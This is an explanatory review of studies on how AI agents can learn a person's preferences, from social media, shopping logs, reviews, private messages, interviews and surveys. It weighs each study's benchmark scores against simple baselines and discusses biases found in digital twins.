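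The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline, covering the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the person how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

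Users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a ranked political tweet below a chronological one about 55% of the time. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and left users feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

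Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so a system that inferred preferences from time spent might keep showing them political tweets they said they didn't want. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this kind of conflict between impulse and reflection.

The evidence for such a conflict within each person is indirect, because Milli and colleagues didn't record which of these tweets the participants engaged with. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the study covered a single moment in 2023, so the size of the effect may differ on today's platform.

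Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also contained fewer tweets from the other side. People might not endorse this new timeline either if they thought about it, so a quick rating of a tweet may not reflect a considered preference.

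### Why real choices are not always better evidence

Real payments avoid hypothetical bias, but they don't always show what a person wants. A tenant who stays on a noisy road may hate the noise but lack the savings for a deposit elsewhere. People can also act on false beliefs, as Sam did with the wasabi.

Abdel Haq and colleagues describe similar problems in estimates of how much people value their lives, which economists often base on the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If a job pays $500 more a year and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a worker who takes it seems to value their life at $5 million. But the job may also be dirtier or more interesting than a safe one, so the extra pay may reflect more than danger. People who take dangerous jobs may also be less worried about danger, and most people are bad at judging such small risks. Someone may also believe that life is priceless and still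 forget to wear a seat belt. An agent that inferred its owner's wishes from the failure to wear one would give more weight to a lapse of attention than to a strongly held belief.

Whether people's words or their actions are better evidence therefore depends on the likely source of error. Purchases are probably better evidence for a familiar product that the owner has often bought at different prices. A careful question may reveal more about a habit the owner is trying to break, or a home they had no realistic alternative to.

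### Combining statements and choices

Since the two kinds of data have different weaknesses, economists often combine them. One approach is to take the relative importance of different features from a survey and their scale in money from real choices. Suppose the tenant's survey answers imply that a quiet street is worth twice as much to them as a commute ten minutes shorter, and their past rents imply that they pay £15 a month for those ten minutes. The quiet street should then be worth £30 a month. This corrects for exaggeration in the survey answers only if the tenant exaggerates both features equally. If they exaggerate more about quiet, £30 will be too high.

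In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) use people's answers to sort them into types and then look at what each type does, so they don't have to assume a fixed relation between statements and choices. For example, someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage is clearly different from someone who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate.

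Their main example is whether poor health makes people stop working. Simply comparing healthy and unhealthy people could mislead, because a trait such as health consciousness may affect both health and retirement plans. So researchers first ask people how likely they would be to work in good health and in poor health. In the invented figures below, 1,000 people are split into two types by their answers.

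| Type, judged by answers | Health | People | Later out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen to work | Good | 400 | 10% |
| Keen to work | Poor | 100 | 20% |
| Less keen | Good | 200 | 40% |
| Less keen | Poor | 300 | 50% |

Without the types, 42.5% of people in poor health are out of work, against 20% of those in good health, a gap of 22.5 points. But people in poor health are more often the less keen type. Within each type the gap is only 10 points. The method calculates

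adjusted rate for a state of health = sum over types of (type's share of everyone × rate among people of that type in that state of health).

Each type makes up half of the 1,000 people, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35% for poor health and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% for good health. The result would be the same even if all the keen people had understated their chance of stopping work, because the answers are used only to identify who is keen.

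This calculation requires answers and later decisions from the same people. Often, though, the answers are in one data set and the decisions are in another that covers different people. Méango and colleagues show how to calculate the range of results that would fit both. In the example, the two data sets would show that, among people in poor health, 42.5% stopped working and a quarter were keen, but not how many of the keen ones stopped. If nothing else is known, the effect of poor health could be anything from −2 to 47 points. Background facts recorded in both data sets can narrow this range, as can assumptions about how closely answers and actions are related.

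The method still needs strong assumptions. The answers must capture every trait that influences both health and the decision to work, and the same traits must affect what people say and what they do. For matched data, each type must also include people in good health and people in poor health, or there is nobody to compare. Some people may fall ill because of a stressful job that they would have left anyway. If their answers don't reflect the stress, the method will put them in the wrong group.

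Méango and colleagues applied the method to a large American survey of older people. In 2016, some participants under 65 estimated their chance of working two years later, and the 2018 survey recorded whether they were working. Based on their answers, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from their real decisions was smaller, and using the answers to adjust for differences between people changed it little. If the assumptions hold, hypothetical bias was a bigger problem here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

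The method estimates averages for yes-or-no decisions, so it can't produce the tenant's exact price for a quiet street. But with matched data from many tenants, a developer could find out how often those who gave the same answers as this one signed up at £30. That rate would be a better starting point than dividing £60 by a ratio from studies of other goods, although this tenant might still behave differently from the others.

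## Predicting people from real behavioural logs

Testers can check an agent against held-out actions from a person's real log without asking that person anything. The score measures how well the agent predicts behaviour. Checking whether it also captures what the person wants requires evidence from outside the log, such as survey answers, and only a few small studies have made that comparison. The comparison is easy with invented users because their designers decide what they want. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such users, but a test of this kind can't show whether real logs reveal real preferences.

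### Three months on a video app

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniBehavior, a test built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million daily users. The test covers 200 people from September to November 2025 and contains 2.12 million interactions. The logs include 22 kinds of action, recorded as people watch videos and live streams, search, shop and write to customer service.

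The researchers grouped users by age, gender, activity and interests, and selected the person closest to the centre of each group. This gives a varied sample but may leave out the most unusual people. They also discarded the longest 0.1% of viewing times, since a phone left playing unattended would produce such records.

In each of 6,000 tasks, a language model had to predict what a user did, given a short profile of the user, up to 32,000 tokens of their history (a token is a word or part of one) and a description of what was on the screen. The table compares the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three human annotators.

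| What they had to predict | Claude Opus 4.5 | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, shares and similar actions on videos | 33.05 | 50.21 |
| Time spent watching a video | 64.19 | 68.83 |
| Actions in live streams | 31.70 | 46.79 |
| Actions on advertisements | 51.16 | 54.76 |
| Actions in the shop | 29.98 | 41.46 |
| Messages to customer service | 57.21 | 74.63 |
| Average | 44.55 | 56.11 |

The average of 44.55 combines three different measures, so it is not the percentage of actions the model predicted correctly. The score for watching time depends on the size of the error relative to the length of the video. For messages, another language model judged how closely the prediction resembled what the user wrote.

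The other four rows are F1 scores, which suit actions that people rarely take. Users liked, shared or otherwise reacted to videos in only about 9% of cases, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 91% of the time and tell us nothing. F1 gives no credit for correct predictions of "no". It combines precision, the share of predicted actions that really happened, with recall, the share of real actions that the model predicted:

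F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a user likes 9 videos out of 100 and a model predicts 15 likes, 5 of them correctly, its precision is 5/15, its recall is 5/9, and its F1 is 42%. Always predicting "yes" would score roughly 16%, and always predicting "no" would score zero. Claude Opus 4.5's 33% on videos is therefore well above guessing but far from reliable.

The other ten models averaged between 32 and 42, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 39.07. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

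A more careful reader could also score higher than the annotators' 56.11. The annotators were strangers with engineering degrees who searched through a long log for clues, and they made avoidable mistakes. For instance, they noticed that someone liked food videos but missed that the same person always skipped restaurant reviews. They assumed that people who watched beauty videos would buy beauty products, and that people who watched a lot would press "like" a lot. They also answered only 100 tasks from each part of the app, so their lead over the models is approximate.

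The real ceiling on prediction accuracy depends on how predictable the users are. A retest can't easily measure that, because the users would already have seen the videos.

### What a person's own history adds

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model was using information about the individual by giving Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, the user's own history, another user's history or no history. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen action that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

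| History given to Qwen3-235B | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| None | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Another user's | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A second model showed a similar pattern. The logs therefore contain information about the individual that a language model can use. Without that information, the user's profile and the details of the video were nearly useless. This is better evidence of personalisation than a high score alone.

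However, the individual information may not be about taste. Suppose half the users like 17% of the videos they see and the other half like 1%, regardless of topic. If the tester calculates AUC across all users together, an agent that could tell only which half a user belonged to would score 0.74. That is higher than Qwen3-235B's score, even though the agent couldn't predict which of two videos any user would enjoy more. A tester can rule this out by calculating AUC separately for each user, so that the videos a person liked are compared only with videos the same person didn't like.

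An action can also be a poor guide to what someone wants. In one of the OmniBehavior tasks, a man watched a video about stone-ground flour to the end, rewinding parts of it. Three hours later he opened the shop's page for a bag of stone-ground flour. Nine of the eleven models predicted that he would add it to his cart, but he didn't. He had reached the page from his list of orders, so he may already have bought some. An agent that concluded from this that he dislikes the flour might therefore be wrong.

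Longer histories didn't reliably improve predictions. Models received between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens of history from each of 66 users who had more than 128,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept improving as the history grew, but several models did not. In one case about a user's interest in phone accessories, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly with 48,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B needed 96,000, enough to include the user's earlier search for the phone itself. With 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B got it wrong again, even though the added records contained further signs of interest.

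Older records seem to contain useful clues. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to trace 180 purchases and similar events back through the logs, then checked the results by hand. Over 60% of the events drew on something the user had done more than three days earlier, and 82% involved more than one part of the app. But these figures rely on hindsight. Someone who already knows that a user bought a phone will easily find the earlier search for it, whereas an agent predicting the purchase has to distinguish that search from all the others that led to nothing.

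Summarising the history helped a little. With only the most recent records, Qwen3-235B had an average F1 of 21.1. Using periodic summaries instead raised this to 24.3, while retrieving similar records lowered it to 20.4. Retrieval did better than condensed memories on LUNAR, but LUNAR's tasks were requests in words, for which similar records are often the relevant ones, whereas records of similar videos may not explain why someone scrolled past a particular one.

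### Too eager and too alike

The models made systematic mistakes on OmniBehavior. Real users responded to less than 10% of what they saw, but models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated users' engagement by 40% to 60%. An agent with this bias would treat mild interest as a wish to buy. The models also wrote more polite messages than real customers, who tended to use words like "fake", "broken" and "hurry up". An agent that complained this politely for its owner might give up a refund the owner would have insisted on.

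The predicted users were also too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues described each person by how often they took each of 19 actions, then divided the typical difference between two samples of one person's behaviour by the typical difference between two people. For real users the ratio was about 0.29, so two people differed much more than two samples from the same person. For the predicted users it was between 0.7 and 0.87, so two users differed only slightly more than two samples from the same user.

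Some of this could be reasonable, because the safest guess about someone with few records is close to the average. But that doesn't explain why the models overestimated nearly everyone's activity. Predictions close to the average may be good enough for a company that wants to forecast total sales, but not for an agent that acts for one person.

### Predicting the next click in a shop

Shopping logs should reveal more about preferences than likes do, because some sessions end with a purchase. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers who had agreed to share their data. At each step, a model received a text version of the current page and all the customer's earlier actions in the session, and had to predict whether the customer would click on something, type a search or leave. A prediction counted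 as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, including the item clicked or the words typed.

DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, had the highest accuracy of the models with no extra training, at 11.86%. The researchers then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on other sessions from the site. The logs don't record customers' reasons for their actions, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate a plausible reason for each one. Fine-tuning on the actions alone raised the small model's accuracy from 4.25% to 16.67%, and adding the generated reasons raised it to 17.26%.

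The fine-tuned model learned some of the customers' habits. After a customer searched for "tee conector", it correctly predicted that they would search again with the spelling fixed, whereas Claude clicked on a product. Models without this training bought things far more often than customers did, perhaps because developers usually train and test shopping agents on completing purchases.

For *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected a smaller but richer dataset. Over four weeks, a browser extension recorded 692 sessions from 51 Amazon shoppers and sometimes asked them why they had just done something. The shoppers also completed a survey about their personality and shopping habits, and some gave an interview. GPT-4.1 exactly predicted 21.51% of next actions with this profile information and 22.06% without it, so the profile did not improve its accuracy.

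Training on the same data helped much more. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several predictions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. An exact match earned up to 2,000 points for typing the right search but only one for clicking on a review, to keep the model from concentrating on easy actions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Next actions predicted exactly |
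|---|---|
| None | 7.32% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.72% |
| Fine-tuning only | 35.14% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 39.58% |

A model trained only with reinforcement learning never predicted that a shopper would leave, and it got only one of 76 typed searches right, because it could get most of its reward by predicting common clicks. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning exposed the model to some of the rarer actions.

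The 39.58% isn't directly comparable with the 11.86% on Amazon's own logs because the data sets differ. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the OPeRA data, at about 15%.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the profile contributed after training. The model scored 39.58% with the right person's profile, 37.80% with none and 28.94% with someone else's. The right profile therefore added only 1.8 points to having none. Most of the 10.6-point gap between the right and wrong profiles probably arose because the model had been trained to rely on the profile, so false information lowered its score. That makes the gap weaker evidence of personalisation than its size suggests. The profile helped more in predicting how a session would end, where the F1 score was 79 with it and 60 without it.

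### Why exact matches are a severe test

An agent could represent its owner's preferences perfectly and still fail most of these tasks. Suppose the tenant on the noisy road wants soft, reusable earplugs for under £15. The agent predicts a search for "reusable earplugs", but the tenant types "ear plugs for sleeping". The agent predicts a click on the pair the tenant eventually buys, but the tenant looks at two others first. Both predictions are wrong, even though the agent would have bought the right earplugs.

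Lu and colleagues point out that shoppers make typos and semi-random clicks that even the same person might not repeat. Nobody has measured how often shoppers would repeat their own clicks in the same situation, so these scores can't be converted into normalised accuracy. The models also worked from text, while the shoppers could see photographs of the products. In the OPeRA tests, clicking on the wrong thing was by far the most common error, which GPT-4.1 made in 61% of all cases. Some of those clicks may have come from misunderstanding the shopper, but others may have been as sensible as the shopper's own.

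Exact matching can also reward an agent for predicting actions that have nothing to do with preferences. People who type a search usually press the search button next, and a model can learn this without learning anything about what they like.

Predicting only whether a session ends in a purchase avoids the problem of exact wording, but the scores need a baseline. In the Amazon logs, 14% of sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions were similar, a model that always predicted a purchase would have an F1 of about 24%. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower, at 20%, and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored higher, at 34%. Even a correct prediction is weak evidence of how much the customer wanted the product, since they may have left because of the price or bought it as a present.

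### From browsing to shopping attitudes

The OPeRA survey lets researchers test whether browsing reveals what people say about themselves. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a profile of each of 46 shoppers from their browsing alone. For every action, the model listed the alternatives on the page and suggested beliefs that would explain the choice. For example, someone who chose a decorative air freshener over plainer ones might value "subtle luxury". A program selected up to 50 varied beliefs per person, and the model then wrote seven different personality sketches that could each explain them. Each profile took about 620 requests to the model and cost about $79.

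The model used these sketches to predict each person's answers to 12 statements, such as "I look carefully to find the best value for money when shopping online." People had answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.6%, but this is not the share of answers that the model got right. They scored each prediction as

accuracy = 1 − (distance between predicted and real answer) / 4.

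A prediction that is one point off therefore earns 75%, and the average prediction was 0.94 points off.

The score is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent with no information would get. The simplest such agent answers 3 every time. Its score depends only on how far people's real answers lie from the middle:

| Share of people answering 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Average distance from 3 | Score for always answering 3 |
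|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 20% each | 1.2 | 70% |
| 0%, 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% | 1.0 | 75% |
| 10%, 25%, 30%, 25%, 10% | 0.9 | 77.5% |

Chen and colleagues compare their method with two other ways of using the model, which scored 71.9% and 72.5%, but not with giving the same answer every time. If the shoppers mostly avoided the extremes, always answering 3 would have done about as well as the full method.

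A slightly better constant guess would be the typical answer to each statement. Most people probably agree that "getting high-quality online products is very important for me". If 20% answered 3, 40% answered 4 and 40% answered 5, always guessing 4 would score 85%. The method scored above 85% on several statements, including one about doing a lot of research before buying, but that score may only reflect that most people say they do.

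The same study's personality results suggest that the profiles contained little individual information. The model estimated five personality traits, also on a scale of 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.76. Using the published average for the general population as the estimate for everyone gave a larger error of 0.84, but using the average of these 46 people gave a smaller error of 0.66. The average correlation between predicted and real traits was only 0.10, with a likely range from −0.05 to 0.26. Calculating a similar correlation across people for each attitude statement would show whether the model could tell a bargain hunter from a big spender.

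The profiles did help predict clicks. With them, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 25.69% of next actions exactly, against 19.09% with no profile and 17.06% with a profile based on the shopper's survey and interview. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean their profiles represent people better, because descriptions of past shopping episodes may simply suit the task of predicting clicks. Their profiles may also have drawn on the same actions they were used to predict. The researchers held back some sessions when they tested predictions of product categories, but they don't describe doing so for clicks.

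The category test did use held-out sessions. For each of the 27 shoppers, at least one of the model's top three categories was right. Always naming the most popular categories achieved the same for 24 of them.

### From reviews to product choices

People's posts are a more direct source, because they often contain opinions. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built agents for 200 of the most active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each agent could retrieve passages from up to 1,000 of its user's posts and comments, including posts on other subjects.

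To test the agents, the researchers found 163 posts in which 85 of these users had compared two options, such as two types of screen, and said which they preferred. The agent had to choose between the same two options using only what the user had written earlier. Xuan and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.73%, which would be 143 of the 163, but they also state that 149 were correct, which would be 91.4%, so one of the figures must be wrong.

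Either figure is far above the 50% expected from guessing, but that is too low a standard because enthusiasts agree about many features of monitors. If 80% of the posts favoured the more popular option, an agent could score 80% by always choosing it, without reading any posts. The researchers found that agents without access to the posts all answered similarly, but they don't report how many of the 163 comparisons those agents got right, which would show how much the posts added. They describe one success that popularity can't easily explain, in which an agent correctly chose a lower resolution for a user who thought the higher one was overrated.

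An agent may also have found the same opinion in an earlier post. That would be good evidence for someone choosing a monitor, but the agent would have looked up a stated preference, as agents built from surveys or interviews can, rather than inferring it from behaviour.

Xuan and colleagues then gave their agents a conjoint survey, which market researchers use to estimate how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between whole products. The 200 agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each made 16 choices between two monitors that differed in screen size, shape, panel type, refresh rate and resolution. In a logit model of the 3,200 answers, panel type had the most weight (33% of the total), followed by resolution (29%), while shape hardly mattered.

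These results are plausible, but the Reddit users never took the survey, so we don't know whether they would have made the same choices. Xuan and colleagues call this their study's most fundamental limitation. The survey also left out price, so its results could suggest that someone cares more about the panel than the resolution, but can't tell us how much extra they would pay for either.

### Ten years of one person's messages

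Private messages might reveal more than public reviews, since people write them to friends about everyday life. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 messages from one volunteer, covering about ten years, to build five versions of an agent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. One was fine-tuned on the messages, two could look up relevant messages or memories, and two combined fine-tuning with lookup.

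The volunteer and the five agents answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Judges saw the six answers to each question in random order and ranked them by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five judges were strangers who had read a short profile, and they ranked the answers of one agent, which looked up memories without fine-tuning, above the volunteer's own. The other seven, who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the real answers first.

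Fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and looking up messages mainly helped with opinions. For example, when asked whether they were more drawn to big cities or small ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The agent with fine-tuning alone wrote that it was a tough question and that both had their appeal, while the fine-tuned agent that also looked up messages wrote that small cities were too slow.

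The combined agent's wording also came closer to the volunteer's as the researchers gave it more years of messages, up to about eight. Adding older messages didn't help and may have made the match slightly worse. The match was measured by counting overlapping words, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent's opinions became more accurate. The messages also came from only one person, so the right amount may be different for other people.

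The friends judged whether an answer sounded like the volunteer, not whether it was true. Two agents had learned from the same messages, but when asked about favourite films and programmes, one named mysteries and science fiction and the other named action and fantasy. A friend might find either answer believable. To find out which agent better represents the volunteer's taste, a tester would have to compare the agents' answers with the volunteer's own, and preferably with what the volunteer later watched.

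## Agents built from interviews, surveys and past votes

A developer can ask people for their opinions instead of inferring them from clicks and messages. Agents built from the answers are a useful comparison for agents built from logs, because the people they represent have spent hours describing themselves. A log may still reveal things that nobody mentions in an interview. But if an agent built from such detailed answers can't predict a person's choice, a developer needs good evidence before relying on a log to predict it.

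### Two hours of interview

The best-known agents of this kind represent 1,052 American adults. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview each person for about two hours about their life story and views on social issues. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

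For each person, a language model received the interview transcript and answered the survey as that person. Other versions of the agent received the person's survey answers (except the one to be predicted), both the transcript and those answers, or only demographic facts such as age, race and political party. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

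The results have changed as the team revised the paper. The first version reported a normalised accuracy of 85% for agents built from interviews. A later revision, under the original title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported 83%. The latest version uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reports raw match rates. The last column of the table shows these rates divided by the participants' own consistency of 79.5%.

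| Agent's information | Normalised accuracy, earlier revision | Raw match rate, latest version | Normalised accuracy, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 74% | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 83% | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 82% | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |
| None (always gives the most common answer) | – | 59.3% | 75% |

An agent that gave everyone the most common answer would have a normalised accuracy of 75% (bottom row), which makes the other results less impressive. Demographic facts add almost nothing to that baseline. Interviews cover half of the distance between the baseline and the participants' own consistency, and the two sources together cover two-thirds. The true shares may be smaller, because an agent can in principle predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do.

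The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of the interview lowered the match rate only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so much of it was redundant. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that two hours comes nowhere near capturing a whole person but seems to be "enough to gather a sense of your attitudes".

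Bernstein and two other members of the team have founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. The interviews are private, so outsiders can't rebuild the agents that used them.

### Choices with real money

The economic games gave a very different result. Participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. Park and colleagues put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the agent's choice was from the person's.

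| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Agent with demographics | 0.27 |
| Agent with interview | 0.28 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The sample's average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| The person's own choice two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the agents were not statistically significant, and none clearly beat the average choice. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), the earlier revision reported a normalised score of 0.66 on the games and 0.80 on personality. A model fine-tuned on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

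This is a serious limitation for a preference agent, because the games were the part of the study where participants' choices affected their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. The games were small and artificial, so an interview might still help an agent predict what its owner would pay in rent. The researchers propose adding observed behaviour as a possible remedy, and cite earlier work in which a model predicted people's later actions from a passive record of their computer use. They did not test the combination, so we don't know whether adding such a record would make up for what the interviews missed.

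### Nineteen new studies

Survey questions about politics, religion and family are also fairly close to what the participants had already discussed. A team based mainly at Columbia University tested digital twins on less familiar topics. It started from Twin-2K-500, a public data set of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and reactions to prices. The first twins built from these answers were 72% accurate, or 88% of the participants' own consistency, but their developers didn't compare them with agents given only demographic facts.

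Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with all of the person's earlier answers in the prompt.

Accuracy here is again one minus the distance between the predicted and real answers, as a fraction of the scale. Random answers already earn 0.629 on this measure, so it helps to rescale the scores:

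chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 0.629) / (1 − 0.629).

| Agent's information | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers therefore raised the corrected score from 0.28 to 0.32, and the demographic facts alone did about as well. Even the corrected scores overstate how well the agents did, because random answering is a low standard for comparison. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, random answers would score 0.67 and always choosing the middle would score 0.75.

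The benefit of the additional answers is clearer in the correlations, but it is small. If answers followed bell curves, a twin with a correlation of 0.20 would be right 56% of the time about which of two people would give the higher answer, compared with 55% for an agent given only demographics. Noise in people's answers explains part of the shortfall. If the answers had a reliability of 0.5, for example, the twin's correlation with people's underlying views would be about 0.28. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had an average correlation above 0.23.

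### Comparing people or comparing questions

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, such as 0.86 for personality. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each participant, while their own study calculated them across participants for each question. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Three people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and an agent gives the same three ratings for each person.

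| | "Honesty matters to me" | "I would pay for a quiet street" | "I enjoy queueing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent, for everyone | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Across the three statements, the agent's answers correlate with each person's at 0.98 or higher, because nearly everyone likes honesty and dislikes queueing. But the agent can't predict that Ana would be more willing to pay for quiet than Cleo. Peng and colleagues count the correlation across people as zero in such cases.

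In the Stanford personality results, too, the scores of agents given only demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with their participants' scores, but their average error of 0.65 points was the same as the error from predicting the sample's average scores for everyone.

The comparison across people tests whether the agent has learned anything specific to its owner. An owner might reasonably care more about the comparison across questions, since the agent has to weigh the owner's options against each other. But an agent can do well on that comparison by predicting what almost everyone prefers, which it could do without any data about its owner.

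Twins' answers can correlate well with people's answers and still be wrong. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts answer 3 for both, while twins with fuller data answer 3 and 5. The fuller twins put the two people in the right order, but all four answers are off by one point. If these ratings were prices, the fuller twins would overbid for both owners.

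### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five patterns in the twins' mistakes. In one, which they call insufficient individuation, the twins were too much like the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those of a model given no personal information and 0.252 away from those of the real person.

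The twins were even closer, at 0.132, to agents that had only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues treat this as evidence of stereotyping. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in the same data set, a few profile variables predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the people's.

These two findings matter a great deal when twins are used to simulate a population, but they are weaker evidence that an agent predicting one person is faulty. With a correlation of 0.20, an agent minimises its squared error by varying its answers only a fifth as much as people do. Human answers also contain random slips, which put them further from any prediction.

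The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, a pattern called representation bias. If a company sold such twins as agents, its poorer customers would probably get worse representation for the same price.

The twins also had ideological biases. Compared with their human counterparts, they expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less concern about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. An agent with this last bias might accept a data-sharing agreement that its owner would refuse.

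Finally, the twins were hyper-rational. They tended to answer factual questions correctly where people got them wrong, and they didn't reproduce the attraction and compromise effects. They showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known experiment, so tests based on published studies can overstate how closely twins match people.

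The latest Stanford agents did better on the first two distortions. Agents given only demographic facts gave the same answer as their own participant on 61% of survey questions and the same answer as a generic agent on 75%. Agents given interviews and survey answers matched their participant on 73% and the generic agent on 64%. Richer information did not make the agents less hyper-rational in the economic games.

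A better model may explain some of the contrast with the Columbia twins. But interviews already helped considerably in the Stanford team's earlier analysis, which used an older model, GPT-4o, so the choice of questions probably matters too. Ten minutes of interview about religion helps an agent predict its owner's answer to a survey question about religion, but not whether its owner would apply for a particular job.

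### Twins from ordinary surveys

Both teams collected their data specifically to build agents. Companies are more likely to have years of miscellaneous answers gathered for other reasons, and two 2026 studies test whether these are good enough.

Kinzinger and Hartmann used a German household survey that has run for 41 years and covers work, family, spending and other topics. They built twins of 500 respondents and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best average correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the Columbia figure. The held-out questions came from the same survey as the information used to build the twins, which probably made them easier, because facts about someone's job and household are often easy to guess from their other answers on the same topics.

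In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with a Dutch panel. They built agents from panel members' answers from before 2023, then had the agents predict the same people's later answers to questions from different parts of the survey programme. On the panel's regular questions, a model with no personal information gave exactly the right answer 48% of the time. Background facts such as age and income raised this to at most 52%, and earlier answers raised it to at most 54%.

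The agents did best on questions that most people answer alike and with people who answer in common ways, and worst on subjective questions and with unusual respondents. This is discouraging for personal agents, because people whose tastes match the majority's need them least.

Kinzinger and Hartmann present their survey as a stand-in for companies' customer databases. The comparison is reasonable for repeated customer surveys but weaker for purchase records, because the German data consists entirely of survey answers. Their result doesn't show that a company could build an equally good twin from purchase records.

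### How many human answers a twin can replace

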